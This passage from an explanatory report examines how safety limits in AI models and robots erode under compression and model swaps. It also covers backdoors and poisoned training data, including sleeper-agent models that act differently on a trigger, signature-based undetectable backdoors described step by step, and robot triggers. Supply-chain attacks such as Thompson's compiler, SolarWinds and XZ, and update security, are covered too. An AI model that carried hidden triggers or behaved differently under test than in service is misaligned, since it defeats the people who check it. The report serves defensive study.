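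The robot had never learned to apply a safety limit, so fine-tuning had no working limit to erase. In simulation, its success at both safe and dangerous tasks rose as training continued. A clumsy robot can therefore pass a safety test by failing at the dangerous task, for example by dropping a knife. An update that improves its grip would make it more dangerous without removing any protection.

The team then added as many refusal examples as there were safe demonstrations. In these examples, the robot approaches the objects but returns to a safe position. On the physical arm, dangerous completions fell from 198 to 2 in 500 trials, while success at safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%. With two failures in 500 trials, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.3%. That is a large improvement but could still be far above the failure rates that a safety function needs.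 In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs of tasks that looked nearly identical.

### Storing weights with fewer bits

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights. A model with 7 billion weights needs 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If those values run from −0.75 to 0.75 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.25. Each error is small, but rounding changes nearly every weight.

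Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found that all four quantization methods they tried made two older chat models less safe. Compressing Llama-2-7B-Chat to 4 bits with AWQ, one of these methods, raised the success rate of one attack from 29.8% to 42.4%. Some methods use sample data to guide the compression, and the choice of data can matter more than the rounding. With one such method, harmful requests succeeded 18.5% of the time when the samples were harmless and 77.4% of the time when the team used ten harmful ones. The researchers also developed a repair that adjusts only the weights most important for safety, and report that it made the compressed models as safe as the originals.

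Ordinary quality checks can miss the damage. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) audited 51 combinations of model and storage format. In 7 of 11 builds made with AWQ or GPTQ, two similar methods, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality held steady or improved. In builds that used GGUF, another common format, at 4 bits and above, refusal changed by less than 3 points, as graded by an AI judge. The audit still rejected one of the six 4-bit GGUF builds.

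Compression can also make a model stricter. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three small models of the kind run on phones and laptops. Compressed to 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B obeyed 34.8% of prompts designed to get around its refusals, down from 45.0%, though it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. But when 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B was given the first words of a compliant answer, it continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change, and none of the 8-bit builds differed measurably from its original.

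Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. When he shuffled the rounding errors among the weights, the average effect was close to zero. When he reversed the sign of every error, the change in behaviour also reversed. The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, which differs from build to build. This may help explain why Kadadekar found large drops in refusals in AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B, while the same model became stricter in Kaya's default format. However, the two studies also used different prompts.

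Testing every build takes time, so Kadadekar devised a quick screen that checks for changes in the wording of refusals. It flagged all ten builds with a hidden or nearly hidden safety loss and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed builds. But Kadadekar had calibrated the screen on those same builds, so it must be recalibrated and tested again before a manufacturer can rely on it elsewhere.

### Removing weights

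Pruning deletes weights, or whole layers of a network, to save memory and time. Many language models tolerate it well, but robot-control models may not. Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Run with Scissors*, pruned a model that controlled a physical humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, by removing the two smallest weights in every group of four. Before pruning, the robot put an apple in a bin in 90% of its trials. Afterwards, it never succeeded, and 90% of its trials were unsafe. The robot kept moving even though it could no longer do the task, and its arms hit its own body or the table, or moved out beyond the table's edges.

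The team could restore much of what pruning removed without training the model again. For each layer, they subtracted the pruned weights from the original ones and stored a compact approximation of the difference as two small tables of numbers, A and B. When the robot runs, each layer computes

output = W·x + A(Bᵀx)

where W is the pruned layer and x is its input. The second term puts back the most important part of what was lost. On the humanoid, this correction fully restored safety by the team's measure and brought task success back to 60%. There were only ten trials per model, enough to reveal a collapse but not a small remaining risk. In a navigation simulation, unsafe runs rose from 23% to 46% after pruning and fell to 19% with the correction.

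Tran, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *PruneCheck*, chose which parts of a robot policy to remove by running it and comparing results, rather than by scoring each part's importance. They cut 24 connections in a VLA model to one, and the success rate over 500 runs fell only from 93.0% to 91.8%. This is good evidence that careful pruning can preserve skill, but they measured only task success, so it does not settle whether safety survived.

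Pruning also weakens refusal in text. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that small language models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before layers were removed and 29% to 51% afterward. Retraining a Qwen model on data that included safety examples restored its original refusals, but the model also went back to refusing about half of all harmless prompts. With a method that left out the safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

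*What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang and Lange, 2026) used more than 19,500 household commands to test models compressed by pruning. Models of the standard design worked well within a narrow range of pruning but deteriorated sharply beyond it. They lost the details of a command before its general intention, so a model might correctly decide to switch something off but choose the wrong appliance. Heavy pruning also made some of them refuse ordinary commands.

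Pruning can even strengthen a limit if engineers choose which weights to remove for that purpose. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing weights linked to unsafe answers raised a model's refusal rate on one set of harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. The effect of compression on safety therefore depends on which weights engineers remove and whether they test refusals afterwards.

### A new model behind an unchanged device

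Some devices send their requests to a model on another company's servers. That company can replace the model without changing any file on the device, so the device's signature check won't detect the change. Waymo chose and dated the release that changed its cars' predictions, but a manufacturer that uses another company's model may depend on that company to announce the change.

A replacement model may have quite different limits from the original, even if both are well made. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests in Cao's tests, and Ministral-8B complied with 24.3%. Replacing Llama with Ministral would multiply the rate by about 35.

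A manufacturer can ask the provider to keep a fixed version available, and can send the hosted model the same set of harmful requests every day. With 200 requests, a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 5% would raise the expected number of failures from 2 to 10, which is easy to notice. The manufacturer should track the total number of failures rather than individual answers. In one of Kaya's tests, 8-bit compression changed the grade of 3% to 10% of the answers, but the changes in both directions nearly cancelled out.

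### Limits that fail on a signal

Daily tests work only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in service. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. Qi's team demonstrated this by training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless three particular words followed them. In a standard safety test, its replies to harmful requests received the worst grade 4.2% of the time without the three words and 63.3% of the time with them.

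A tester who knew about the words could find that backdoor at once. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious trainer can do much better. Their construction uses a digital signature, the same tool that protects software updates:

1. The trainer creates a secret key, which can sign messages, and a public key, which can only check signatures.
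2. The trainer adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.
3. The checker treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is invalid, the classifier's normal answer goes through. If it is valid, the checker changes the answer.
4. To use the backdoor, the trainer takes any input and alters a small part of it so that it contains a valid signature for the rest.

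Random testing will not find such an input. If one input in 2¹²⁸ carries a valid signature, a tester who tried a billion random inputs a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding one.

The word "undetectable" has two exact meanings in this work. In the black-box sense, the tester can send inputs to the model and see its answers but cannot look inside. Without the secret key, no efficient method can tell the backdoored model from the original, or find even one input on which they differ. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Someone who opens the model might recognise the signature checker, which the construction does not hide, but still could not produce an input that activates it.

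A backdoor is undetectable in the white-box sense if no efficient method can tell whether the model has one, even when the tester has the full model, including every weight, and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this stronger result only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. In their constructions, the trainer follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to larger models whose inner workings the trainer has scrambled with a cryptographic technique called obfuscation.

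These proofs show what a malicious trainer could do, but they are not evidence that anyone has done it to a product. A signature must also reach the model intact, which is easy in a file or network message but harder through a camera, where light and movement alter every pixel. Error-correcting codes can make the signature more robust. When a manufacturer buys a trained model, the model could pass every test and still contain a backdoor.

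### Poisoned training data

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor by slipping examples into the training data, without controlling the training itself. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many examples this takes. The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and added documents that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text. About 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every model size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

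This study found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. It had been reasonable to expect that an attacker would need to control a fixed share, which would make large models harder to poison. The finding also held when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even as they increased the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

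The main 250-document result concerns a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is simpler than one that makes a robot ignore a person. Souly's team did not test whether such backdoors survive the safety training that companies give models before release. Earlier evidence was mixed. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, found that backdoors with hidden triggers could persist through safety training, especially in larger language models. However, Hubinger's team planted its backdoors later in training than Souly's team, which planted them during the first stage.

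A backdoor can also stay inactive until someone compresses the model. Both Kaya and *Q-resafe* cite work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave once quantized. A safety test of the original model would miss this, so the manufacturer has to test the exact compressed file it installs.

### Triggers that move a robot

Researchers have planted similar backdoors in robot-control models. In *BadVLA* (2025), attacks in simulation succeeded more than 95% of the time when a small patch appeared in the camera image. The robot still completed more than 95% of its tasks when the patch was absent. Everyday objects such as a red mug also worked as triggers. *State Backdoor* (2026) used the starting position of the robot's arm as the trigger, so nothing unusual appeared in the camera image. It reports over 90% attack success across five models and five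 real-world tasks, without loss of normal performance.

Physical trials show that these attacks can work outside simulation. *AttackVLA* (2025) combined an object in view with a phrase in the instruction to make robots carry out a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to take over a robot's movements for a sustained period. That would be ten demonstrations in a set of 1,000, which is how many safe demonstrations the *HazardArena* team used in simulation.

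The researchers in these experiments could tamper with the training and knew the trigger, so the high success rates do not measure how likely an attack is. But a real attacker might have a similar opportunity, since many manufacturers do not train their models alone. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that poisoning a small fraction of the demonstrations can plant a backdoor, including when a customer sends data to an outside fine-tuning service.

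### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Poisoned data may leave statistical traces in a model, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that existing detection methods would often expose backdoors planted that way. The same methods fail against the researchers' own white-box backdoors. A manufacturer that cannot rely on detection can still try to disable any backdoor the model might contain.

One way to weaken a backdoor is to keep training the model on clean data. When Souly and colleagues did this for at least 1,700 steps, a backdoor that had worked nearly every time slowly became less reliable. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they tested only three cases, too few to explain why. The backdoor made a text model switch from English to German when triggered, so the result may not carry over to robots.

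A skilled attacker can defeat this remedy. Goldwasser's team proved that a trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under standard further training. A planted backdoor could therefore outlast fine-tuning that weakens the model's honest refusals. But an owner who fine-tunes a model and finds its weights unchanged has good reason to be suspicious.

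Another option is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers. If the attacker's alteration is much smaller than the noise, the original and altered inputs produce nearly the same average, and the backdoor has little effect. This protection is proven only up to the chosen noise level. An attacker who knows that level can use a larger alteration, and too much noise makes the model worse at its normal work. A robot would need enough noise to hide a trigger without also hiding a pedestrian.

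The manufacturer can also control training done by an outside company, which can use cryptographic methods to prove that it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data. A trainer can hide a backdoor just by choosing the random numbers used in training, so the manufacturer has to supply those numbers or verify where they came from. These proofs require much more computing than the training itself. They also work only if the manufacturer knows which procedure and data to ask for, so they cannot protect one that buys a finished model because it lacks that expertise.

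## Can a supplier or intruder plant code that removes the constraint?

A supplier or intruder can plant code that removes a safety constraint, and the manufacturer may then sign that code and send it to every device as a genuine update. An ordinary program, such as the delivery robot's speed check, can contain a backdoor just as an AI model can, because the program passes through many companies and tools before it reaches the robot.

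### From source code to device

Engineers call this chain of people, companies and tools the software supply chain. Someone can insert code unseen at every stage.

| Stage | What happens | How code can enter unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Programmers write, review and store the program | A trusted contributor, or someone using a programmer's account, hides code in files that few people read |
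| Libraries | The manufacturer adds components from elsewhere, including trained models | A component's released version differs from its public source, or a model arrives poisoned |
| Compiler and build tools | These programs turn source code into files that a processor can run | A tampered tool adds code to the files it processes |
| Build server | A computer runs the tools in order | An intruder swaps a file during the build |
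| Signing | The manufacturer signs the finished file | The signature also covers anything inserted earlier |
| Delivery | Servers or online stores distribute the file | Someone replaces the file or hijacks the update server |
| Device | The software runs | The supplier has included an undocumented service |

### A backdoor with no trace in the source code

Tampering with a compiler is especially hard to detect. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His attack works because programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, then use the old version to build the new one. Thompson built it up in steps:

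1. It is possible to write a program that produces an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra code and copy that too.
2. A compiler can pass on information that its source no longer contains. To add a symbol for the vertical tab, which is character number 11, a programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and builds a new compiler. The programmer can then replace the number in the source with the symbol itself. From then on, the number exists only in the compiled compiler, which passes it to each successor it builds.
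3. An attacker adds code to the compiler that recognises the Unix login program. Whenever the compiler builds that program, it makes the program accept a secret password as well as the user's real one.
4. The attacker adds more code, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into any new compiler.
5. The attacker builds and installs this compiler, then deletes both additions from the source.

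The compiler's source is now clean, but the infected compiler adds the backdoor whenever it compiles that source. A similar compiler could recognise the delivery robot's speed check and replace 1.5 m/s with 3 m/s. Reviewers would still see 1.5 m/s in the source, and a proof about the source would still succeed. A tool that checks the compiled code against the source, like the one available for seL4 on some processors, could expose the change.

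*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. But if programmers happen to change the compiler's source so much that the hidden code no longer recognises it, the next version will be clean. An attacker can reduce that risk by planting several pieces of code that look for different patterns.

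### Compiling twice

Wheeler's answer to Thompson uses a second compiler from an unrelated developer. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source code and T the second compiler, and let c(s, T) mean the program that T produces from s. The tester compiles the source twice:

B = c(s, T)

C = c(s, B)

The tester then compares C with A, bit by bit. B and A usually contain different machine code, because different compilers produced them. But if A is honest, both behave as s describes, so they turn the same input into the same output. Compiling s with B must then give the same file as compiling s with A, which is A itself. If A contains hidden code that is not in s, C will lack that code and the two files will differ. (When an older compiler built A, the tester uses the older compiler's source in the first step.)

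Wheeler gave a formal proof that a match shows that A corresponds to its source code. He demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate backdoor. The proof has several assumptions:

- T contains no hidden code that affects this particular result. It can be slow, or even malicious in other ways.
- T interprets the programming language as s requires.
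- The compiler that s describes always gives the same output for the same input.
- The tester can trust the computers that run the test and the program that compares the files.

Someone still has to review the source code, because a match does not show that it is harmless. A date stored in one of the files can also cause a mismatch when there has been no attack. Wheeler found it hard to recreate the GCC that came with Fedora Linux, even with help from Fedora's sponsor, Red Hat, because distributors did not always record exactly how they had built a file.

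Tools other than the compiler can also spread a backdoor. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026), Malka, Sharma and colleagues tampered with strip, a small program that removes unneeded information from finished files. Their copy of strip was one of about twenty ready-made programs from which developers build NixOS, a version of Linux. When the build process compiled a new strip from clean source, the tampered copy processed the result and infected it. Each infected copy then infected the next until the build ended.

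The infected tool then added code to almost everything else. Of the 3,791 programs that the team could start from a command line, 3,790 printed the team's test message. The exception was the browser Firefox, whose build instructions do not run strip. Every package still built correctly, and no functional test failed. The team ran this experiment on its own copy of NixOS and assumed that an attacker could replace one of the programs the build starts from.

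Malka and colleagues point out that Wheeler's method would miss this attack if the tester changed only the compiler, because the infected strip would process both files. Wheeler had suggested a broader test that treats all the build tools as part of the compiler and rebuilds them on a separate trusted system. A clean copy of strip on that system should expose the infected one. The GNU Guix project has instead cut its starting set of programs to a few hundred bytes and builds everything else from source code that people can inspect.

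### SolarWinds and the build server

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. Intruders broke into the company's systems and installed a tool, which investigators named Sunspot, on a server that built Orion. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, the tool checked every second whether the server was running Microsoft's build program. If the server was building Orion, Sunspot saved a copy of one source file and replaced the file with a version that contained a backdoor. It restored the original when the build ended.

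The intruders took care not to cause build errors, which would have led developers to investigate. Sunspot replaced the file only if it matched the version the intruders expected, and the added code switched off compiler warnings about itself. As a rehearsal, the intruders had put harmless test code in an update that SolarWinds sent to customers in October 2019, as Krebs on Security (2021) reports. By February 2020, they were inserting the real backdoor, which SolarWinds signed and distributed through its normal updates.

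About 18,000 organisations downloaded the malicious updates, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026). The updates had valid signatures, so a signature check would not have detected the tampering. If a robot maker's build server were infected in the same way, the stored source code could limit the robot to 1.5 m/s while every signed update set the limit to 3 m/s.

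### XZ Utils and the half-second delay

Enyedi reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend directly or indirectly on XZ Utils, a free compression package. A contributor slowly gained the maintainers' trust and received the right to change the code. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in early 2024, contained a backdoor that could let an attacker run commands on a computer without logging in.

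According to *Build Code is Still Code* (2026), the attackers hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data, because changes to the main program would have been obvious. They then altered the scripts that prepare the package for compilation so that the scripts extracted the hidden code and linked it into the compression library. One essential line was missing from the public code repository and appeared only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Linux distributors download.

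Andres Freund, a programmer who says he is not a security researcher, found the backdoor largely by luck. He noticed that remote logins on his test systems were using too much processing power. In one measurement, a failed login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. He traced the delay to the compression library and published his findings on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Most Linux distributions that had adopted the new versions of the library had done so only in pre-release editions.

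Freund thought the contributor was more likely a participant than the victim of a computer break-in, because the contributor had discussed supposed fixes on several mailing lists. The backdoor entered the library only during builds of Debian or RPM packages for Linux on x86-64 processors, the type in most PCs and servers. It would not have affected a robot that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer with a different type of processor.

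### A remote-access service in a robot dog

Researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that the Go1, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree, starts a remote-access service called CloudSail whenever it boots. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), published by Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), explains that the service could give Unitree, or anyone else with the right access key, complete control of the robot. The robot's documentation did not mention the service, and owners had no chance to refuse it.

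Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reports that anyone who found a public web interface could see where the robots were and watch live video from any that were online. An attacker could also take full control if the owner had not changed the default password, "123". The researchers confirmed the flaw on each other's robots and found that robots at universities including MIT and Princeton could have been vulnerable at some point.

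Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for the outside company's service and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. It said that such services were common in robots and that its newer models had a more secure version. Researchers later found a separate Bluetooth flaw in some of those newer models. Unitree also shut down the service behind the Go1's backdoor.

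People disagree about whether Unitree meant to create a backdoor. John Moolenaar, who chairs a US congressional committee on China, called it intentional. Makris told Axios that he and Finisterre could not tell whether it was deliberate surveillance or "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". Either explanation could account for an undocumented service that uses a commercial product made for reaching equipment behind firewalls. The danger to the robot's owner is similar either way, because a stranger with a stolen key can use the service whether it is a deliberate backdoor or a forgotten maintenance tool.

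The researchers first raised their suspicion with Unitree on Twitter in December 2023. After they published their findings in March 2025, Unitree cancelled the key within two days. But the service remained on the robots, and AHA! warned that a new key would restore access.

### A fake Claude Code extension

Attackers can also plant code through AI programming tools. On 29 October 2026, an attacker placed malicious copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, in an extension store run by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key exposed by Fireworks, a company that trained and ran AI models for Cursor.

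The key gave access to stored records from AI coding sessions, a few of which contained users' passwords or access keys. The attacker used these to reach some of Cursor's internal tools and found a credential for the servers that delivered extensions. Open VSX, the extension store's original source, never held the malicious version.

The copies were available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. Each copy tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the user's computer. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, this failed on most machines because the extension lacked administrator rights. The extension still added the attacker's login key and sent back details of the computer.

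*Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) points out that editor extensions run with the user's permissions, so a malicious one can immediately read the user's files and source code. If the victim were a robot engineer, an attacker with working remote access could change a speed limit under the engineer's name, and the change would then go through the normal build and signing. There is no evidence that this happened.

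### Which defences would have caught them

The table gives a judgement about each case, assuming that someone had used the defence before the attack became known.

| Defence | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | Unitree Go1 | Claude Code extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | No | Only with the release archive included | Yes, with access to the start-up files | Only with the delivered file included |
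| List of components | No | No | Yes, if complete | No |
| Reproducible build | Yes | Only when starting from the repository | No | Yes |
| Build provenance | Perhaps, through isolated builds | Partly | No | Yes, if the store checked it |
| AI-assisted audit | Perhaps | Yes, in a later test | Perhaps | Probably |

Code review works best on code written openly for others to read. SolarWinds' developers could have reviewed every line in their repository without seeing the backdoor, which appeared only during builds. To find the XZ backdoor, reviewers would have had to question compressed test data and compare the release archive with the repository. A computer can easily make that comparison if someone decides to run it.

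A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product. It would have listed Orion and XZ correctly but would not have shown that either contained malicious code. After Freund's discovery, a manufacturer with good SBOMs could have found its affected products in minutes. A complete SBOM for the Go1 would have included CloudSail, but a supplier that leaves a service out of its manual may also leave it out of the SBOM.

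A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source and tools gets an identical file. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) traces the idea to the company Cygnus in the 1990s and notes that Bitcoin's developers adopted it in 2011 to protect users' wallets from altered software. If someone had rebuilt Orion on a clean computer, the result would have differed from the signed update. A comparison would also have shown that the fake extension differed from the genuine one.

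*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) points out that a reproducible build doesn't help if it begins with a compromised archive, as it would have for anyone using the XZ release. Comparing the two builds would also fail to expose the infected strip if both builders used it. Most device makers keep their source code secret, so customers cannot rebuild the software themselves. Wheeler proposed that trusted organisations could run the check confidentially and publish only a fingerprint of each approved file.

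Build provenance is a signed record of how and where a file was built. Level 3 of SLSA, a widely used framework for such records, requires builds to run in isolation. Isolation might have stopped Sunspot, which stayed on the build server between builds. For XZ, provenance could have shown that the release archive did not come straight from the repository, although the attackers could then have moved the missing line into the repository. According to *Build Code is Still Code*, a related defence, which keeps test files out of reach during compilation, would have blocked the XZ backdoor as the attackers built it.

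In May 2026, attackers took over the release process of TanStack, a widely used set of web programming tools, and published malicious packages with valid provenance records. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, the security firm StepSecurity explains that a provenance record identifies the process that made a file but does not show whether that process was "behaving as intended". SLSA (2026) replied that the signatures were valid but that the build system did not meet Level 3's isolation requirements. Both points can be true, so a device maker that relies on these records needs to check the build system as well as the signature.

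AI can audit compiled code, which is useful when the source code is clean or secret. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) compared XZ 5.6.0 with an earlier version and had AI models summarise the differences in the compiled code. GPT-5 correctly identified the update as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged it harmless when working from its own summaries, but malicious when given GPT-5's. This is promising, but it is only one case, and GPT-5 came out more than a year after the backdoor became widely known, so it may have learned about it in training.

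False alarms could also make such audits less effective. Suppose a manufacturer receives 5,000 component updates a year and an audit wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff would have to investigate 50 harmless updates a year. If a malicious update arrived once a decade, they would see about 500 false alarms for each real attack and might start to dismiss alarms.

A manufacturer can also test the constraint on the final signed file. If planted code simply raised the delivery robot's limit to 3 m/s, a short test drive would reveal it. Code that activated only on a certain date or radio signal would pass that test, so the manufacturer would still need an independent rebuild from reviewed source.

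### What the attackers wanted

None of these cases involved a known change to a physical safety limit. The SolarWinds intruders wanted access to particular organisations, and SecurityWeek reports that they appear to have picked only a few hundred customers for further malware. The XZ backdoor and the fake extension were also built to give remote access to computers. The Go1's service could have let someone move a robot dangerously, but the researchers demonstrated this only on their own machines.

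Documented attacks on physical limits are very rare. The two best-known examples are Stuxnet, which damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran by changing their speed, and Triton, which targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Both attacked industrial plants, and there appears to be no public record of a supply-chain attack that removed a safety limit from a robot, car, drone, aircraft or medical device in service.

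This probably reflects attackers' past goals more than their abilities. Intruders who can replace a source file on a network company's build server could also replace a file containing a speed limit on a robot maker's build server. Such an attack might also be hard to recognise. If planted code let the delivery robot pass someone at 3 m/s once a month, the manufacturer would probably look for an ordinary bug first.

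## How are over-the-air updates secured, and how does that security fail?

An attacker who cannot get code into a manufacturer's build can instead attack the system that delivers updates. That system can replace the software on every device in a fleet, so an attacker who took it over could remove a safety constraint from all of them within hours. Manufacturers protect it with a series of checks, most of which run on the device.

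### From the developer to the running device

In a draft advisory on update mechanisms, ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, sorts the threats into seven stages, from building the package to recording the result. An update to the delivery robot's speed check might go through these steps:

1. The manufacturer builds the new software as a single file and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
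2. The manufacturer signs the hash with a private key and uploads the file and signature to a server. The robot holds the matching public key.
3. The robot downloads the file, recomputes the hash and checks the signature. It also checks that the file is meant for its model and has a higher version number than its present software.
4. The robot has two memory slots for software. It keeps running from slot A while it writes the new version into slot B, so a power cut halfway through does no harm.
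5. Once the robot is parked, it restarts from slot B.
6. If the new version fails to start after, say, three attempts, the robot returns to slot A.

The restart includes a second round of checks, called secure boot. A small program in the processor's read-only memory runs first and checks the signature on the bootloader, which loads the operating system. The bootloader then checks the operating system, which checks the programs that drive the robot. Secure boot can catch altered software that someone wrote directly into the memory chip, bypassing the download checks. It offers less protection after the robot has started, because an attacker who breaks into a running program can change the robot's behaviour until the next restart.

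A spare slot roughly doubles the memory the software needs. A cheap motor controller may have room for only one version and a small recovery program, so an interrupted update can leave the controller unusable until someone resends the file. UN rules require cars to return to the previous version or a safe state after a failed update.

The fallback in step 6 also depends on what counts as a failure. The Jeep update of October 2025 would have passed a test of whether the telematics box started, because the cars lost power later, on the road. A robot maker could include the safety constraint in the start-up test. The robot would give its speed check a recorded scan of a person two metres away, request 3 m/s forwards and then backwards, and return to slot A unless the output stayed within 1.5 m/s both times. The test would take less than a second and check the installed file on the device itself.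 It would catch many accidental faults, but not a failing sensor or planted code that recognises the test.

### Why one signing key is not enough

If a manufacturer signs everything with one key, a thief who copies that key can sign any software for any device. Replacing the stolen key is also difficult, because the devices use it to check the message that names the new one. The thief can sign such a message too, and might send it first.

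The Update Framework (TUF), a design that grew out of academic research published in 2010, divides responsibility for securing updates among four roles with separate keys. Each role signs a small file that the device checks before it installs anything.

| Role | What it signs | What a thief could do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role | Take over all the other roles |
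| Targets | The hash and size of each approved software file | Nothing without the snapshot and timestamp keys |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the lists that belong together | Nothing without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot file | Hide new releases until the other files expire |

The timestamp key is the least powerful key and the most exposed. It signs a new file every day or so, so it has to be on a server connected to the internet. The root keys can stay in a safe, since the manufacturer needs them only to change the list of keys. Every file has an expiry date, after which devices reject it.

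A role can also require several signatures. Suppose the robot maker gives three employees the targets keys A, B and C, and the robots require valid signatures from any two of them. A thief steals B, breaks into the server that holds the snapshot and timestamp keys, and signs a speed check that allows 3 m/s near people. The robot rejects the file because it has only one valid targets signature. The root key holders then publish a new list that replaces B with a new key, D, and the robots stop accepting B's signatures. If an employee loses a key, the other two can still sign updates.

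The benefit depends on noticing thefts. If any given key has a 2% chance of theft each year, a manufacturer with a single key has about a 26% chance of losing it to a thief within 15 years. Under the two-of-three rule, suppose the company discovers every theft and replaces the key by the end of the year. The chance that thieves get two keys in the same year is then

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

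or 0.12% a year, which adds up to about 1.8% over 15 years. If nobody notices the thefts, the stolen keys accumulate and the chance is about 17%. These figures also assume that the thefts are independent. If all three keys are on the same server, one break-in is enough.

### Two repositories for one car

A car is harder to update than a delivery robot. It may contain more than 100 electronic control units (ECUs), the small computers that run the brakes, engine, screen and other parts. Many companies write the software for these units. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) describes third parties that stay in continuous contact with the carmaker to operate updates. The right combination of software also differs from car to car.

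Uptane adapts TUF to this problem with two repositories, which are servers that hold signed files. The image repository lists all the software the carmaker has approved, and people sign its lists with keys they keep offline. The director repository selects the software each car should install. Each car first sends the director a signed report of what its ECUs are running, and the director replies with signed instructions for that car. The director has to sign thousands of different instructions quickly, so its keys are online.

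An ECU with enough computing power installs a file only if the director and image repositories both list it with the same hash. An intruder who controls only the director can send a car the wrong approved software but cannot add new software. One who controls only the image repository can approve malicious software but cannot instruct a car to install it. However, Uptane lets very simple ECUs check only the director's signature and rely on a more powerful computer in the car for the rest. If an intruder controls both the director and that computer, the image repository no longer protects those ECUs.

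### Attacks that use genuine software

An attacker without any keys can still misuse software that the manufacturer signed. In a rollback attack, the attacker sends a device an old version with a known vulnerability, then exploits it. The old version's signature is still valid, so the device must also reject any version number lower than the highest it has accepted, which it stores in a counter that can only increase.

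In a freeze attack, the attacker controls the device's network connection and keeps resending last month's signed files. The device finds no update, and a vulnerability that the manufacturer has already fixed stays open. If each timestamp file expires after one day, the device can tell by the next day that something is wrong. It can't obtain the missing update, but it can alert its operator or drive more slowly. This check needs a reliable clock, because an attacker who sets the clock back can prolong the freeze.

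A mix-and-match attack combines genuine parts from different releases that nobody has tested together. Suppose the delivery robot's navigation code sends speed limits to the motor firmware in metres per second in release 7, but in kilometres per hour in release 8. A limit of 1.5 m/s is then sent as 5.4 in release 8. If an attacker delivers the navigation code from release 8 with the motor firmware from release 7, the firmware reads 5.4 as metres per second. The robot cannot go that fast, so the limit has no effect, even though every file has a valid signature. The snapshot file prevents this by specifying which versions belong together.

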